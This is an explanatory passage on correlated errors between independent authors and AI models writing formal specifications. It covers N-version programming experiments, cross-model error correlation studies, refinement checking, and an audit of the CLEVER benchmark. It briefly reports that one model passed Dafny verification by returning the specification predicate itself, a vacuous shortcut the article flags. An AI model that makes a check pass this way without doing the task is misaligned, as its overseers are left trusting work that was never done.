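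Rules that mention an author are harder to apply. If people review code manually before release, version 4.0.1 of the payment card industry's data security standard, from 2024, requires a reviewer other than the author. If an AI wrote the code, the developer who asked for it could claim to be that other person and so approve a change they had requested. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it barred the developer who assigned a task from giving the required approval, but another person can still approve the change without reading it.

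## Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

A rule that someone else must approve a change can ensure that two people take part, but not that they make different mistakes. Likewise, two specification authors can work for separate organisations with separate budgets, never communicate, and still leave out the same requirement.

Authors can work separately without their errors being statistically independent. Two authors err independently if learning that one of them missed a requirement doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too.

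### How often two authors miss the same requirement

Suppose each author misses a fraction p of the requirements, and r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, r is 0, and if both authors always miss the same requirements, r is 1. The chance that both miss a given requirement is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The p² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from a shared tendency to miss the same things. With p = 0.1 and r = 0, both authors miss the same 1% of requirements. With r = 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. A comparison exposes an omission only if the other author avoided it, so it would catch 90% of each author's omissions when r = 0 but only 45% when r = 0.5.

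Authors who have no contact can still make correlated errors, because some requirements are harder than others. In an invented example, 90 of 100 requirements are easy, and each author has a 5% chance of missing any one of them. The other 10 are hard, and the chance of missing each is 55%. Each author misses 10% of the requirements overall, but both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which gives a correlation of r = 0.25. Keeping the authors apart would not reduce that figure, because the example already assumes they have no contact.

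The authors may also differ in skill. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate of shared omissions can never exceed the lower of the two authors' miss rates, so one careful author limits it however careless the other is.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

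Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Predictions of its reliability often assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

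Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All 27 programs were written from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The system reads radar data, evaluates fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the main trial of one million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

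Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

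About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer works with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. Each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them.

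Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three former students objected. They blamed a casual programming process, inadequate testing and the small size of the programming problem. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

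Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Because voting compares outputs, they argued, it matters whether programs fail together, not whether their faults look alike. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had caused failures on the same inputs. The critics' study had not tested for independence, and its 64-page specification determined much of the design.

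Their best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of those critics, John Kelly. The group ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce the correlation, since nobody had run a controlled comparison. For the most critical software, experiments may never settle the matter. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

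Using extra versions still improved reliability, even though their failures were correlated. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability estimates could be too optimistic if they assume versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's students started from a carefully corrected specification, but authors who write separate specifications start from a plain-language request, and an ambiguous request can mislead both of them. Using different notations is not enough to make the specifications independent. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, and they point out that only the syntax was independent.

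### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of these tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

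Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Voting still reduced failures, as a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times.

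A broader study had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the share rose to 71.8% on unusual inputs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model.

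Studies of models answering questions report the correlation r directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it among 15 models from nine companies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini on tasks such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models whether claims were true. The last column of the table below applies the formula to authors who each miss 10% of requirements.

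| Study | Task | r | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging whether claims are true | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Chen | Hard multiple-choice questions | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Chen | Easier questions from several fields | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Shi and colleagues | Safety-related judgements | 0.60 | 6.4% |

The last column is only a rough guide because these tasks are not specification writing, but it suggests that r = 0.5 is more realistic than r = 0.

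Choosing models from different companies helps a little. In Chen's easier set, the correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is more useful than checking who made the models.

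The studies disagree about whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even across companies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The difference may come from the tasks, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

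The formula suits omissions, because two authors who both omit a requirement leave the same gap. If both misread a requirement, a comparison will still find a difference unless they misread it in the same way. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one collection of questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% on Colombian law. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

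A third or fourth author may also add less than the correlation between pairs suggests. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted fewer than half as many, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

### Two models formalise the same clinical trials

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested formal specifications directly. The experiment used 96 documents stating who may join a clinical trial, and only those criteria that reduce to numerical limits, such as a minimum age. One model, the specifier, turned the criteria into a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. Another model, the implementer, wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then tried to prove that the method and the predicate always give the same answer.

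In a preliminary test, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 cases on the first attempt. The success rate is weak evidence of how the models read the trials, because every question of interpretation had already been settled in the list.

Maji then had each model read the original text. The implementer received the names and types of the specifier's variables, so that the two parts would fit together, but not their limits. Each pair had one attempt at each document. The table leaves out documents for which a model produced unusable output. A "gap" means that one model set limits that the other did not, and a "contradiction" means that they set incompatible limits on the same variable.

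| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | Gap | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

GPT-4.1-mini's own readings agreed on only 54 of 91 documents. The strongest pair, in the last row, agreed on 33 of 96 and contradicted each other on 41. In one of Maji's examples, one reading required patients to be at least 18 and the other required under 18. In another, the readings were "over 18" and "at least 18", which differ only for patients who are exactly 18.

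Swapping the roles of GPT-4.1-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano changed the agreement rate from 53.0% to 14.3%. As implementer, GPT-4.1-nano found limits for an average of 44% of the specifier's variables, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1-mini. The design may also favour a weak specifier, because the method uses only the variables that the specifier found and ignores any criterion that only the implementer noticed. A specifier that finds few variables is therefore easier to agree with, much as a weak specification is easier to prove.

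Agreement was also lower for documents with more limits. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, its two readings matched on 33 of 42 documents with one to three limits (79%), 19 of 36 with four to seven (53%), and 2 of 13 with eight or more (15%). Much of this fall is expected, because every limit in a document has to match. If two readings agreed on each limit 89% of the time, independently, they would match completely on 79% of documents with two limits, 56% with five and 31% with ten. The agreement rate for whole documents can therefore be low even when agreement on individual limits is fairly good.

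One of the agreements was spurious. GPT-4.1-nano found no numerical limits in the text, noted this in a comment, and wrote a method that just returned the result of calling `MatchSpec`. Dafny accepted the method because a predicate always agrees with itself. Tan's model had done the same with the farm-area function, and declaring the predicate as ghost code would have prevented it here too. Maji found the case by searching the method for the predicate's name, which would miss a less direct shortcut. Excluding the case lowers the agreement rate for that pair from 14.3% to 13.2%.

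Maji ran the experiment three times. The average agreement rates stayed within about two percentage points of those in the table, but the results for individual documents were less stable. With the strongest pair, only 51% of documents fell into the same category in all three runs. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from chance variation in what a model writes. A second attempt by the same model can expose errors caused by this variation, but it is much less likely to expose an error that the model makes every time.

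### What agreement and disagreement show

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two specifications give different answers for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong about that patient, or the text doesn't determine the answer. Either way, somebody has to make a decision, and the patient's case shows what they need to decide. A failed proof is weaker evidence, since Dafny sometimes fails to prove true statements.

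Disagreement does not show who is right. Maji had no answer key, so the contradictions could be the specifier's mistakes, the implementer's or both.

The strength of agreement between two authors as evidence depends on how correlated their mistakes are. Suppose each author misses 10% of requirements, and they agree on a requirement when both include it or both omit it. If their misses are independent, they agree on 82% of requirements, and both omitted 1.2% of those. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91%, and both omitted 6% of those. Agreement is then still better evidence than one author's word, but it only reduces the risk of an omission from 10% to 6%.

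A pair of authors whose mistakes are more correlated also agrees more often, so choosing a pair by its agreement rate would favour the one that leaves more errors undetected. GPT-4.1-mini's 59.3% agreement with itself therefore doesn't make it a better choice than the stronger pair, which agreed 34.4% of the time. The stronger pair's lower agreement could mean that it made more mistakes or that it exposed more of them.

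In some settings, models often agree on false answers. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that 8% to 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false in three of their data sets. The figure was below 3% in a fourth, which was made up of simple factual statements. In Maji's experiment, two models agreed on a formal predicate that no patient could satisfy.

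### Literal and interpretive instructions

Maji gave the two roles different instructions. The specifier had to read the text literally and keep each limit exactly as written. The implementer had to consider what the trial's designers intended, and could supply a number where the text only implied one. So even when GPT-4.1-mini was compared with itself, the two roles were reading the text in different ways.

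The instructions probably explain part of the disagreement, since a number that only one model is allowed to infer will often appear in only one specification. They may also explain part of the result of the role swap, because exchanging the models also exchanged their instructions. Maji acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the instructions, which would require giving each model both sets of instructions in both roles.

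Evidence from programming is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues asked models for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach, and the choice had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Changing the model reduced the overlap in failures about twelve times as much as changing the prompt. But *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites three studies in which different prompts led to different patterns of bugs. None of this settles Maji's case, because Nogueira and colleagues' prompts changed how to solve a problem, whereas Maji's changed what counts as part of the problem.

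Different instructions can also increase disagreement without making the models' errors less correlated. If both models overlook a limit on kidney function, giving them different rules for inferring ages won't reveal the omission. An owner looking for mistakes should therefore give both models the same rules of interpretation. Comparing a literal reading with an interpretive one is more useful for finding places where the reader has to fill something in.

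### Whether a person adds more than another model

People and models seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer from each group of three. The groups' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, while the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. If two authors each missed 10% of the requirements, these correlations mean that both would miss the same 6.4% if they were both models, and 4.7% if one were a group of people. The people were about as accurate as the models overall, but they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items.

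Evidence from medicine and forecasting suggests the same. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model's list of five diagnoses omitted the correct one, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while earlier research had typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Both studies used models that are now old, and none of the three studies asked people to write formal specifications.

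Models learn from what people have written, which limits how different their mistakes can be from people's. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had models complete code that programmers had once got wrong, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original bugs. Pairing a model with a less accurate person can also produce more shared omissions than pairing it with a second model. Suppose a model misses 10% of requirements, a person misses 30%, and the correlation between their omissions is 0.3. The general formula then gives 7.1% of requirements missed by both, compared with 5.5% for two models that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5.

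The benefit of adding a person also depends on when that person sees the model's work. On questions Sonnet got wrong, groups of people working alone were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that first saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time, although they did better on questions Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop, but accuracy fell similarly with a second method of assistance, which used Gemini.

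It is therefore safer for a person to write down what the program must do before seeing a model's specification. The notes can be informal. For the array search, one line requiring the function to find x whenever x is in the array would be enough to expose the flaw in specification A, even if two models had each written it.

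## Comparing two specifications by proof

A note that the function must find x exposes the flaw in specification A only if someone compares the note with the formula. When both texts are formal, a solver or proof assistant can compare them. It can prove that two specifications impose the same requirements on every program, or find an input and output that one allows and the other forbids, but it can't determine which specification the user wanted.

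### When one specification refines another

Specification T refines specification S if every program that meets T also meets S. Write P and Q for preconditions and postconditions, with a subscript for the specification they belong to. To show that T refines S, it is enough to prove two statements for every input x and output y:

1. P_S(x) implies P_T(x).
2. P_S(x) and Q_T(x, y) together imply Q_S(x, y).

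Suppose a program meets T, and take any input that S covers. By statement 1, T covers that input too, so the program's output satisfies Q_T. By statement 2, the output also satisfies Q_S.

The implications run in opposite directions because a precondition restricts the caller and a postcondition restricts the program. A replacement program may accept more inputs than the old specification required, but not fewer. It may return only some of the outputs the old specification allowed, but may not add new ones. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (2016) illustrates the rule for outputs with a Dafny method called `Max`. Its original contract requires only that the result be no smaller than either input, so `Max(3, 5)` could return 100. A later module refines the contract by requiring that the result also be one of the inputs.

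Statement 2 includes P_S because S requires nothing on inputs that fail its precondition. Suppose S has the precondition that x is in the array and the postcondition that r is the first index holding x. Specification B, which has no precondition, refines S. On the array [3, 4] with x = 5, B requires r = −1. S's postcondition would forbid that result, but it doesn't apply because x is not in the array.

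The idea is much older than AI-written code. Zaremski and Wing's *Specification Matching of Software Components* compares specifications to decide whether one component can replace another, for example when searching a library for reusable code. An owner can also use refinement to determine which specification changes need a new proof. A theorem in *Theory of Programs* (2015) shows that unchanged code remains correct if the owner strengthens the precondition or weakens the postcondition. A change in the other direction needs a new proof and perhaps new code.

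The three specifications for the array search accept every input, so only their postconditions matter. B refines C, because the first index that holds x is one of the indices that hold x. C refines A, because A allows everything that C allows and also permits −1 when x is present. Neither relation holds in reverse, since for [5, 5] and x = 5, C allows 1 but B does not, and A allows −1 but C does not.

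A further specification, D, requires r to be the last index that holds x, or −1 if no index holds x. A request to "return the position of x" fits D as well as B. On [5, 5] with x = 5, B allows only 0 and D allows only 1, so neither refines the other, although both refine C. Each allows exactly one output for every input, so both would earn a certificate of strength, and the conflict would appear only when somebody compared them.

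### What the owner should do with each result

Two specifications are logically equivalent if each refines the other, also called mutual implication. Each direction can be proved or refuted separately, so there are four possible results.

| Second draft compared with the owner's | Example (owner's draft, second draft) | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | C, C | Keep either draft, after checking that some program can meet it |
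| Stronger | C, B | Decide whether to forbid an output that only C allows, such as 1 for [5, 5] |
| Weaker | C, A | Decide whether C was right to forbid an output that A allows, such as −1 for [5, 5] |
| Incomparable | B, D | Examine an input on which they differ, then combine the drafts, choose one or loosen both |

A stronger draft may not be better. If the calling code works with any match, B needlessly rules out a parallel search that returns the first match it finds. A stronger draft may even be impossible to meet. If T allows no output for some valid input, statement 2 is true for that input whatever S requires. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) recount an earlier researcher's finding that a well-known set of refinement laws lets a feasible operation be refined into an infeasible one. In their own theory, the infeasible version counts as a refinement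 but not as an implementation. An owner who adopts a stronger draft should therefore ask for proof that every valid input has an allowed output.

Two incomparable drafts may each contain a requirement the other lacks. Suppose one author specifies sorting by requiring the output to be in order, and another requires it to contain the same elements as the input. Neither requirement implies the other, and the owner wants both, so the owner can combine them. B and D cannot be combined, because no output for [5, 5] satisfies both.

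When two conflicting readings are both defensible, the owner has to choose one or decide that the difference doesn't matter. For the array search, the owner could adopt B, D, or the looser C, which accepts any program written for either. The plain-language request should change as well, for instance to "return the first position of x". Otherwise the next person or model to read it will face the same choice.

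### CLEVER and its hidden references

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses mutual implication to grade specifications that AI writes. It adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, a popular set of short Python exercises. People wrote a reference specification in Lean for each problem, which took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review. A model first writes its own specification from the English description, without seeing the reference. It must then prove the two specifications equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference.

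The equivalence theorem says that for every program f,

f meets the reference on all inputs if and only if f meets the generated specification on all inputs.

One problem asks for the sum of x and y. The reference specification requires the result minus x minus y to equal zero, while a model wrote that the result equals x + y. The proof that the two agree took a few lines of algebra. Thakur and colleagues chose such indirect wording so that a model could not copy the program out of the specification. This was the only problem that any model of early 2025 completed from start to finish within the ten-minute limit.

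An owner who only needs to decide whether to accept a program doesn't need the two specifications to be equivalent. If the reference is C and the model writes B, a program proved against B also meets C, but CLEVER rejects B. Requiring equivalence makes sense for judging whether the model understood the request, provided that the request has one correct reading and the reference expresses it.

### An audit finds half of the references wrong

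Neither condition held for much of the benchmark. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all 161 problems, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove equivalence, it had to say whether one specification was wrong or both were defensible, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample.

The audit judged 80 of the 161 references wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings one by one, accepted them all, and are correcting the benchmark. Their agreement is good evidence, since they had written the references and had every reason to defend them. The verdicts came from Claude's runs, but the other two models, whose results did not feed into them, blamed the reference in 77 of 81 faulty entries. (The extra entry had a sound reference that relied on a faulty helper definition.)

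The most revealing run gave Claude drafting guidelines and example inputs and outputs. Its results divide as follows.

| Claude's verdict | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 56 |
| Reference wrong, Claude's specification valid | 70 |
| Both defensible, but different | 31 |
| Claude's own specification wrong | 2 |
| No result | 2 |

Claude therefore judged 157 of its specifications valid, while CLEVER's rule accepted only 56. The count of 157 is less certain than the count of 80 faulty references, because CLEVER's developers did not review the generated specifications. Sosso and colleagues did inspect Claude's reasoning and found it reliable.

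Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in translating an idea into Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". In an array search, for example, the condition "the array is not empty, and r is an index of it" is false for an empty array whatever r is, so no program can meet it. Missing brackets caused 12 more errors. In one of these, a clause about returning −1 was attached to the wrong part of the formula, so a program that always returns −1 met the reference, just as it meets specification A. Other references misstated the task. One described decryption where the exercise asked for encryption, and another selected the smallest prime instead of the largest.

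Trying to prove a program correct would have exposed fewer of these faults. GPT-5.4 identified the reference as the problem in 72 of the 81 faulty entries when comparing specifications, but in only 41 when writing and proving code. In 33 of the 81, it wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty reference. This happened more often when the fault seemed to loosen the requirement (13 of 17 entries) than in the other entries (20 of 64).

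The error rate is probably higher than an ordinary owner's, because the indirect style that prevents copying also makes formulas harder to read. But the authors knew formal methods, spent 40 minutes on each short function and had a colleague check the result. Premise 4 of the argument for separate authorship, that the owner's specification is close enough to what the user wants, was false for many of these small exercises.

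### Readings that conflict without either being wrong

For the 105 entries that the guided run had not matched, Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude for every admissible reading of the problem. Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications, up to four per entry. Only 15 of them, covering 11 entries, proved equivalent to the reference.

Few of the 105 entries matched, mainly because 81 had a faulty reference or helper, which a correct specification should not match. Claude found a match for nine of the other 24. The other two of the 11 matches were false successes, in which no program could meet either specification. Still, listing possible readings is an unreliable way to guess which one somebody else chose. Across all of Claude's runs, the alternative readings raised the number of matched sound references only from 61 to 65, out of 80.

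After the audit, 13 entries remained where the reference was sound but no specification from Claude matched it. In several, the reference allowed the right elements of a list in any order, while Claude required them to keep their original order. Another entry asked for a root of a polynomial. Claude required an exact root, while the reference accepted an approximation within a fixed tolerance that was not in the English description. The task required the Lean program to return a fraction, and x³ + 2 has a root but none that is a fraction, so no program could fully satisfy Claude's literal reading.

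About half of the causes of such conflicts in Claude's runs (73 of 142) involved inputs at the edge of the input range, such as an empty list, a negative number or an unexpected character. English descriptions often leave such inputs out. An owner can prevent many conflicts with little effort by stating in the request how the code should handle these inputs, or that they will never occur.

Which of two specifications is stronger is weak evidence of who was more careful, because models, like people, have habits about how much to guarantee. In the run without guidelines, where Claude's reading differed defensibly from the reference, it was stronger in 15 cases and weaker in one. GPT-5.4's was stronger in four and weaker in 12. GPT-5.4 was also quicker to call the reference wrong. It did so for eight sound references, including five of the 13 that merely differed, so an owner should treat a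 model's verdict of "error" as a claim to check.

### Equivalent specifications can both be wrong

Two specifications automatically pass CLEVER's test if no program can meet either one. For example, without the clause about returning −1, one of B and D requires the first index that holds x and the other requires the last, but neither allows any output for [3, 4] with x = 5. No program can therefore meet either specification on all inputs. Both sides of the equivalence theorem are false for every program, which makes the "if and only if" between them true. Lean would accept the two as equivalent even though they still conflict on [5, 5].

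Claude proved two such equivalences. In one of them, both specifications covered malformed text but allowed no answer for it, so no program could meet either. The proofs were valid, but the benchmark had asked for the wrong theorem. Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first is to compare the specifications on each input separately, so that a program returning 0 on [5, 5] meets one and fails the other. The second is for the checker to require, for each specification, a program proved to meet it, which rules out specifications that no program can meet.

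Comparing input by input can reject specifications that are equivalent. One specification of the Fibonacci numbers might require that f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2), with starting values 0 and 1, while another defines the nth number independently and requires f(n) to equal it. Over all inputs they describe the same function, but at n = 5 alone, a program that always returns 0 meets the first and fails the second. Asking for a program avoids this problem but takes more work.

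Errors that both authors make are harder to deal with, because a correct proof of equivalence confirms them. In three of the audit's runs, the generated specification repeated the reference's mistake. One task was to find the two closest numbers in a list. Both specifications compared only distinct values, so they missed a pair of equal numbers, whose distance is zero. In another, both tests for upper-case and lower-case text accepted keys made of digits. GPT-5.4 repeated that error when it had only the English description, but avoided it once it had example inputs and outputs.

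Shared definitions cause the same problem. CLEVER supplied a helper function for evaluating arithmetic that mishandled division by zero. The reference specification used it, and so did Claude's and Kimi's, so the proofs succeeded despite the error. Anything the two specifications import is part of the trusted base, and somebody has to check it separately.

### Drafting a requirement several times to find ambiguity

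Comparison can also work without a reference. If several formal drafts of one sentence are not equivalent, the sentence may be ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026) tried this in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalized each requirement five times, with its output randomness turned up. For every pair of drafts, the solver Z3 searched for a machine state that one allowed and the other did not.

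The procedure flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). Two of them set the limit for air in the blood line at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The drafts gave different limits for a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The model used the solver's example to rewrite the English, assigning 200 to the lower range. It revised each flagged requirement this way until all the drafts agreed, and the procedure then flagged none.

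Hall and Eiers also report that agreement between pairs of drafts rose from 44% to 100%. The 44% is inconsistent with the experiment they describe. Five drafts make ten pairs per requirement, or 640 pairs for 64 requirements. The 52 requirements without any disagreement account for 520 of those pairs, so agreement should have been at least 81%. The paper doesn't say which pairs it counted. Its margin of error implies about 1,800 pairs before clarification, while the margin for the 100% figure fits 640. The paper also lists 14 different readings of one requirement, so at least that requirement must have had more than five drafts. The two percentages probably describe different sets of pairs, and the count of 12 flagged requirements is the more useful result.

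The clarified text can still be wrong when all the drafts agree. The requirement with 14 readings said that a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The final version says "at exactly the set rate". The drafts now agree because the model deleted the volume option, and a machine that doses by volume might violate the new text. A process that stops when drafts agree favours any rewording that makes them agree, including one that drops a requirement. Hall and Eiers leave the final text for a person to review, and that person should see it next to the original.

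A flag doesn't always mean that the English is ambiguous. One revision merely replaced "put the machine in bypass" with "activate bypass mode", apparently to clarify which of the available variables the model should use. The comparison can also miss ambiguities, because five drafts by one model differ only where that model's interpretation varies.

Other tools look for disagreement without a solver. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that drafts several formulas about how signals change over time, has a model translate them back into English, and compares the translations to find a question to ask the user. This suits people who can't read the formulas, but a translation can lose the difference that matters. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) describes a system that simulates several business processes generated from one text and compares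 their results. It can detect only ambiguities that affect the chosen measures in the simulated cases, whereas a solver considers every state its formulas can express.

### Drafting in two formal languages

Voting among drafts fails when the most common reading is wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles the array search. The task is to return the largest index whose element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 drafts by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight made the same mistake as specification A, allowing −1 even when such an index existed. Only five were correct, so voting would select the wrong specification.

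Their method makes the model express the task in two artificial languages, in the hope that it will not make the same error twice. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes ten ordinary drafts in logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them, in which each fragment becomes a single construct.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
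4. Z3 compares them across the languages, and the system accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one in the other language.

The program splits the drafts into different constructs for each language. For "if p, then q", one language might have a construct for "if p, then …" with a gap to fill, while the other has separate constructs for "if … then …", p and q. Both languages can express every original draft, but never with the same structure, so the model can't write a formula in one and rename its parts to get the formula in the other.

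Dai and colleagues tested three model settings on HumanEval and on harder contest problems. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in their tests and rejected at least one wrong output from each of a set of faulty programs. Compared with the best alternative for each setting, the share of specifications the system accepted that were correct rose by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval and 42.9% on the contest problems. Under the strictest scoring, an average of about 60% of accepted specifications passed on HumanEval and 57% on the contest problems. The remaining specifications, roughly 40%, were either wrong or impossible to check fully within the time limit.

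The method also accepts no specification for most tasks. It produced one for 30% of HumanEval tasks and 9% of contest problems, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. The low rates are partly justified, since the first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks. An unresolved task also harms the owner less than a wrong specification marked as validated.

Writing the two specifications in different languages made their errors only a little less alike. When two HumanEval specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they shared a language and 21.9% if they did not. On the contest problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts by the same model, so a misunderstanding present in all the drafts carries over into both.

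The disagreements may be more useful to an owner than the agreements. In one task, the program must check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The task description does not mention an empty word. In one artificial language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "no" for the empty word, and in the other, all ten required "yes". Anyone who had seen only one set would have thought the question settled. Dai and colleagues conclude that only the user can decide which answer is right.

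### When the solver cannot give an answer

For a language as expressive as Lean's, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of specifications, whether the two are equivalent. Even short specifications can be hard to compare. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number n and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Suppose one specification requires the output 1 for every n, and another requires 1 if the sequence from n reaches 1 and 0 if it does not. The two are equivalent exactly if the conjecture is true. The difficulty also arises outside invented examples, since a proof of correctness for one CLEVER problem depends on the same conjecture.

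Restricting the language avoids the problem. Hall and Eiers used only true-or-false variables and linear arithmetic, with no "for every" statements, so a solver can in principle settle every comparison. This restriction rules out Specification C, which includes the condition that no index holds x, because that condition covers every index of an array of any length. The hemodialysis requirements also lost their references to time, so "stops and remains stopped" became a condition on the machine's current state.

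With a richer language, the owner has to accept "unknown" as a fifth result. Solver timeouts and similar failures were involved in 17.6% of the cases in which Dai and colleagues' method went wrong or accepted nothing. Unknown results are less common when the functions are small and the proving agent is capable. In the audit's first run, Claude ran out of time on four of 161 comparisons. The owner should never treat "unknown" as agreement or conflict, though testing both specifications on sample inputs may still reveal a difference.

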